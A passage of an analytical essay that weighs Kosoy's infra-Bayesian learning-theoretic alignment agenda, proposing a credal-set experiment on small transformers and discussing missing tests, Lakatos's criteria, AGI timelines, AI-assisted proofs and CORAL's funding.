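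Infra-Bayesians would do well to ask their own critics his question. Kosoy expects capable systems to approximate infra-Bayesian agents, and this could meet the sceptic's standard if she or someone else turned it into a forecast about particular networks. A credal set suits such a forecast better than the physicalist definition does, because experimenters can choose a data source with a known range of probabilities, just as Shai and colleagues chose their machines.

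### A feasible test for a credal set

An illustrative experiment could adapt Kosoy's example of a sequence that follows a rule at even positions and is unpredictable at odd ones. A small transformer learns to predict sequences of 0s and 1s in which every even token is 0. Each sequence begins with a marker for a range, such as 0.4 to 0.7, and the chance of a 1 at each odd position lies within that range. Before each odd token, the network chooses between a bet and a safe payment, and training rewards it for what it earns. An adversary sees the choice and then sets the chance to whichever end of the range is worse for the network. The experimenters keep some combinations of payoffs out of training.

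After training, they freeze the weights, offer the network the new bets and search its activations for the ends of the range.

| Measurement | Favours a single distribution | Favours a set |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that a linear map recovers from the activations | One forecast p, or several candidates with weights | Both ends of the range, without weights |
| Values of a bet on 1 and a bet on 0, each paying 1 | They add up to 1 | They add up to less than 1, for example 0.4 + 0.3 |
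| Effect of editing the activations to raise the upper end | Both values change | Only the bet on 0 loses value |
| Choices for 0.5 to 0.6 and for 0.3 to 0.8, with a safe payment of 0.45 | The bet on 1 both times | The bet on 1, then the safe payment |

The network might pass all these tests for a set by learning something simpler, that the chance drops to the lower end whenever it bets on 1. This model of an opponent would lead to the same choices. The experimenters could train a second network on the same ranges, but draw each chance evenly from the range regardless of the network's bet. If only the first network showed signs of a set, they could conclude that networks learn something like one when training rewards it. That would be weak evidence about language models, whose pre-training includes no such adversary. If the second network also valued bets by their worst case, the result would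 be much more surprising and would count in favour of Kosoy's expectation.

The experimenters could also feed both networks odd tokens from a source not used to train either, and record whether their forecasts for the even tokens got worse. Kosoy told AXRP that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are wrong about the odd bits may fail to learn the rule for the even ones. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses. One correctly makes every even bit 0 but gives each odd bit a 0.95 chance of being 1, and the other treats all bits as fair coin flips. If half the odd bits are in fact 1s, then after 50 pairs of bits the evidence favours the second hypothesis by about 950 to 1, and the learner largely abandons the correct rule for the even bits. If the networks' forecasts stayed accurate, the networks would have separated the predictable part of the sequence from the rest. A credal set does this by design, but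 a single distribution can also do it if it treats the two parts as independent.

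## Whether the lack of tests makes the agenda a poor research bet

Nobody appears to have published a test of infra-Bayesianism on a trained network. A funder could hold this against the learning-theoretic agenda as evidence that the theory is wrong, or as a reason to spend the money elsewhere whether or not it is wrong. These objections are separate, because even a correct theory is of little use if it is developed after dangerous AI. It can also make sense to fund a theory that is probably wrong, if the work costs little and would matter a great deal if the theory were right.

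### How far the missing tests lower the odds

Call the agenda sound if its definitions fit capable AI systems closely enough for its theorems to apply to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gave this a probability of 20% before asking about tests. If the agenda is unsound, let there be a 95% chance that nobody would have published a network test by now, since few researchers bother to test a theory that leads nowhere. The reader needs one more number, s, which is the probability of the same silence if the agenda is sound. By Bayes' rule,

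P(sound | no tests) = 0.2s / (0.2s + 0.8 × 0.95).

If s is 0.9, the answer is 0.18/0.94, or about 19%, and the reader has learned almost nothing. If s is 0.5, it is 0.10/0.86, or about 12%. Kosoy's supporters and critics could agree on the other numbers in this calculation and still disagree about s.

Kosoy and Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism about six years ago. Over that period, an s of 0.9 means that a sound agenda would have had roughly a 2% chance each year of leading to a published network test, and an s of 0.5 means roughly 11%.

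There are good reasons to prefer the lower rate. Kosoy's posts from November 2021 to June 2025 announce no experiments on the theory, and a group that isn't attempting experiments will report none whether or not its theory is sound. Outsiders have no theorem stating which credal set a network should hold, and Kosoy declines to discuss heuristic implementations in public. There was also a long delay in singular learning theory. Watanabe set out the theory in a 2009 book, and neural networks were among its subjects from the start, but Lau and colleagues didn't publish a way to estimate the learning coefficient of a large network until fourteen years later.

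However, Shai and colleagues needed only small transformers and linear regression for their work on belief states. A determined outsider could have tried something similar for credal sets with few resources, and perhaps the people who looked at the theory saw nothing worth testing. On balance, a value near 0.9 seems more reasonable for tests on networks, though it would be too generous for toy demonstrations such as the two-step coin game. But anyone can calculate the result of that game beforehand, so the lack of a demonstration is little evidence about whether real AI systems resemble the theory's agents.

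If another six years pass without tests, at the same rates, the 19% falls only to about 18% and the 12% to about 6%. One good experiment could be more informative. If a sound agenda would pass it 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time, a pass would raise the original 20% to 50%, and a failure would lower it to about 6%.

### Lakatos's standard

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by how it develops over time, because scientists can nearly always save a theory from a single bad result. On his account, a programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and auxiliary hypotheses that they change when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate known facts.

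Astronomers made the same kind of change twice in the nineteenth century, with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit was also turning too fast, by 43 arcseconds a century, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. The two proposals were about equally respectable before anyone searched for either planet.

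Infra-Bayesianism has a recognisable hard core, the idea that an agent should hold incomplete hypotheses and judge its policies by the worst case within each. Kosoy and her collaborators have changed a good deal around it. She restricted her 2024 bandit theorem to hypotheses made of equations, and Ogren dropped the monotonicity principle from the physicalist theory. Each change removed a difficulty within the mathematics. A critic could call such changes degenerating because neither predicted anything about an AI system, but they were not made to accommodate an awkward fact, since no observation had gone against the theory.

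There is equally little evidence for calling the agenda progressive. Kosoy told Petillo that a collaborator, Gergely Szucs, was using infra-Bayesian physicalism to create a new interpretation of quantum mechanics. She called this a kind of test case because it showed how the theory could clear up philosophical confusions. However, an interpretation of quantum mechanics normally doesn't change any experimental predictions, so even a very good one would not supply a new fact in Lakatos's sense.

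Lakatos had earlier described another kind of progress in *Proofs and Refutations*, his study of how mathematicians develop their definitions. His main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame made of four mitred pieces gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians used such counterexamples to work out which property of a solid the formula depends on. The agenda does well by this standard. For example, Kosoy withdrew her own answer to the hot-stove objection after finding a flaw in it.

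The agenda would be easier to judge as a science of agents if its proponents had said what result would make them give it up. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that they had hit no obstacle that cast doubt on the entire endeavour, which implies that some obstacle could, but it does not describe one. According to *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, the main risk to Kosoy's preferred order of work is that other people create dangerous AI first. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated request for money to hire another researcher, lists three likely causes of failure: her group might not find a suitable person, the person might lack the necessary skill, or the chosen direction might prove largely unsuccessful.

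These are reasons why the work might not get done or why one part of it might disappoint, but none is a finding that would count against the hard core. Under her order of work, researchers go back to the theory whenever a test shows problems, with no limit on how often this can happen. Theorists could set a limit without running any tests. For example, they might agree to give up on credal sets if someone proved that no class of them rich enough to describe everyday regularities has an efficient learner.

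Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, because some recover. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 counted against him for roughly a century, until researchers found that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes. Yet Lakatos also thought that research foundations should refuse to fund a programme while it degenerates. Paul Feyerabend objected that if a programme can recover after a long decline, nobody can say when further waiting becomes unreasonable. Funders still have to choose when to stop, and in AI safety their choice depends on how soon they expect dangerous AI.

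### Whether there is enough time

In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but she found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes progress as pretty good for the hours people had put in, but says most of the work remained. That December she told Petillo to expect "multiple decades" before AI posed an existential risk and called forecasts of ten years or less a little extreme. In the spring of 2025 she thought it more likely than not that people had over fifteen years. That may be a shorter forecast or only a more careful version of the same one.

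Kosoy also told Petillo that MIRI had turned to outreach and policy because it believed there was too little time to develop the theory. MIRI (2024) gives a broader explanation in a strategy update. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the moderate success of its communications work had given it more hope for that approach. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52.

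But MIRI began retreating from research before ChatGPT existed. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) dates the first reductions to late 2020 and 2021. Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", since neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI describes that push as engineering-heavy, so disappointment with pure theory cannot have been the only reason MIRI changed course.

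In a June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team, whose subject was close to Kosoy's. This later decision fits her account best. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available. In the announcement, MIRI praised the team's work and did not complain about missing experiments.

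In 2026, several forecasters began to expect advanced AI sooner. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) puts the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting very rapid progress, after a year of scepticism about such forecasts.

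These milestones are not the same as AI that poses an existential risk, and a 30% chance by 2028 leaves a 70% chance that they come later or never. Still, anyone who accepts the forecasts will probably expect the agenda to have much less time than Kosoy expects. For example, if the theory needs another fifteen years at its present pace, its chance of having that long might be 55% under Kosoy's 2025 forecast and 20% for a reader with shorter timelines. The table multiplies these figures by the probability that the agenda is sound.

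| Probability that the agenda is sound | 20% chance of enough time | 55% chance of enough time |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (a sound agenda would probably be silent) | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| 12% (a sound agenda would be silent half the time) | 2.4% | 6.6% |

In this example, shortening the timeline lowers the agenda's value more than moving s across its whole disputed range. A shorter timeline also makes the lack of tests more serious. Experiments can wait for better definitions if people have fifteen years or more. But if they have three, the dangerous systems will probably be neural networks much like today's, and a theory that nobody has connected to such networks has almost no way to influence them.

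Kosoy answers that governments might delay dangerous AI. She told Petillo that a delay would only give people more time, and that they would have to use it for something. She thinks theory would be the most important use. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better, and someone would have to develop that understanding. But Soares and Yudkowsky think that humanity should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter people. One critic of *AI Alignment Metastrategy* also pointed out that taking longer and relying on mathematics are separate choices. A civilisation that slowed down could use the extra years for machine learning or psychology.

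A field can also plan for more than one AGI arrival date. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that people should work on what would save humanity if AGI came in 20 or 50 years, as well as on what would help if it came within ten. A reply to the essay *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should concentrate on short timelines, because those worlds are riskier and easier to plan for, since less will have changed. Even if that is right, the agenda occupies so few people that most could still concentrate on short timelines.

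### Machines that prove theorems

AI may also make the theory quicker to finish. By 2026 AI systems had become especially strong at mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check answers easily. Redwood Research expected that by the end of the year they would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it expected the tasks to be closer to hours or days long. Mathematicians can also have a program check every step of a proof by writing it in a formal language such as Lean.

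Much of the agenda's unfinished work would suit such a system. For example, closing the gaps between the upper and lower regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 is a precise mathematical problem, and a system that solved it could save the agenda's few researchers a lot of time.

In an online argument about automating alignment research, one participant claimed that a specialised AI could speed up infra-Bayesianism only as much as randomly chosen mathematicians could. The participant argued that such an AI could prove theorems but would not understand the purpose of the research, and that any system able to contribute with that understanding would be clever enough to be dangerous. Another participant called this overconfident, partly because checking research often takes less time than producing it.

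That reply works better for proofs than for definitions, because no program can check whether a credal set is the right way to represent what a real agent believes. If proofs take up 60% of the agenda's research time and AI makes them ten times as fast, the research would take 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, or about seven years instead of fifteen. Even if proofs took no time at all, six years of work on definitions and everything else would remain.

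In practice the two kinds of work overlap, because theorists often discover that a definition is bad when they try to prove something about it. For example, Kosoy's conjecture about her measure ADAM was false as stated, and a fast automated prover might have found a counterexample within hours. But such a counterexample shows only that the mathematics fails by the theorist's own standards, not that it fails to match real AI systems.

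Faster proofs make the lack of tests matter more. Kosoy counts the richness of a theory as evidence for it, but a large body of theorems is weaker evidence if a machine can derive one from almost any set of definitions. Theorists could also prove many more results from a false assumption before anyone noticed it was false.

AI should also make tests quicker to do. Building a small infra-Bayesian agent, or training a small transformer and searching its activations, mostly means writing programs whose output is easy to check. A theorist with no experimental group could soon give much of this work to an AI system. Once a test takes days instead of months, a sound agenda is less likely to go without one, so s falls. Each further year without tests would then be stronger evidence against the agenda than any of the past six.

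### The size of the bet

The agenda is cheap by the standards of AI safety organisations. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) has only two researchers, Kosoy and Appel, and Kosoy put its spending over the previous year at about $400,000. The money came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, nearly eighteen times as much. At its current rate, CORAL would spend $6 million over fifteen years.

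CORAL's yearly spending looks larger beside the grants that individual researchers usually receive. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants over the eleven months to March 2024, or about $38,000 each, and accepted roughly one application in five. CORAL spends enough each year to cover ten such grants. Its one appeal on a funding website for a third researcher raised nothing, but this is weak evidence of what funders think, since five sources were already paying for the work.

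The main argument for a small, unusual bet is that the field has tried few approaches. A reply to MIRI's strategy update estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had developed original approaches to alignment, many of them sharing similar basic assumptions. It compared them with nineteenth-century physicists, who searched for the ether for decades because they all took absolute rest for granted. If ten projects each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% if they are independent, but only 5% if they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together.

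It is unclear how much independence Kosoy adds. Her mathematics is unlike anything at the large AI companies, but she told Petillo that she reached infra-Bayesianism by thinking about logical uncertainty. That subject grew out of attempts to solve puzzles like Newcomb's problem, and MIRI's researchers studied it too. If that tradition rests on a mistake, she may have inherited it. The reply to MIRI also expressed concern that people were moving into "already developed agendas", and hers is now one of these. The portfolio argument is therefore a good reason to keep the agenda going, but a weaker reason to expand it rather than support someone with a new idea.

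A funder should also ask what the same people would do otherwise. Kosoy told Petillo that her advantages lie in mathematics, not policy, so she would probably contribute less as a campaigner. When MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, at least one member, Abram Demski, found no immediate alternative. He reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that after a little over a month he had no funding and was going back anyway to the research questions he thought most important.

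More promising alternatives are closer to what these theorists already do. They could prove theorems about neural networks, as Aaronson does, or join the experimenters who work on singular learning theory. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, who dissented from its choice of priorities, wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and draw on its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation. For Kosoy and Appel, any such move would mean giving up years of specialised knowledge. A new recruit would have no such knowledge to give up, so the lack of tests is a better reason to hesitate over enlarging the group than to stop funding it.

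CORAL wanted its third researcher to help write papers in its main areas of theory. A funder who likes the agenda but dislikes its lack of experiments could offer to pay for an experimenter instead. This would cost about $200,000 a year at CORAL's present cost per researcher. The funder would probably learn more from a single experiment as informative as the one imagined earlier than from waiting several more years.
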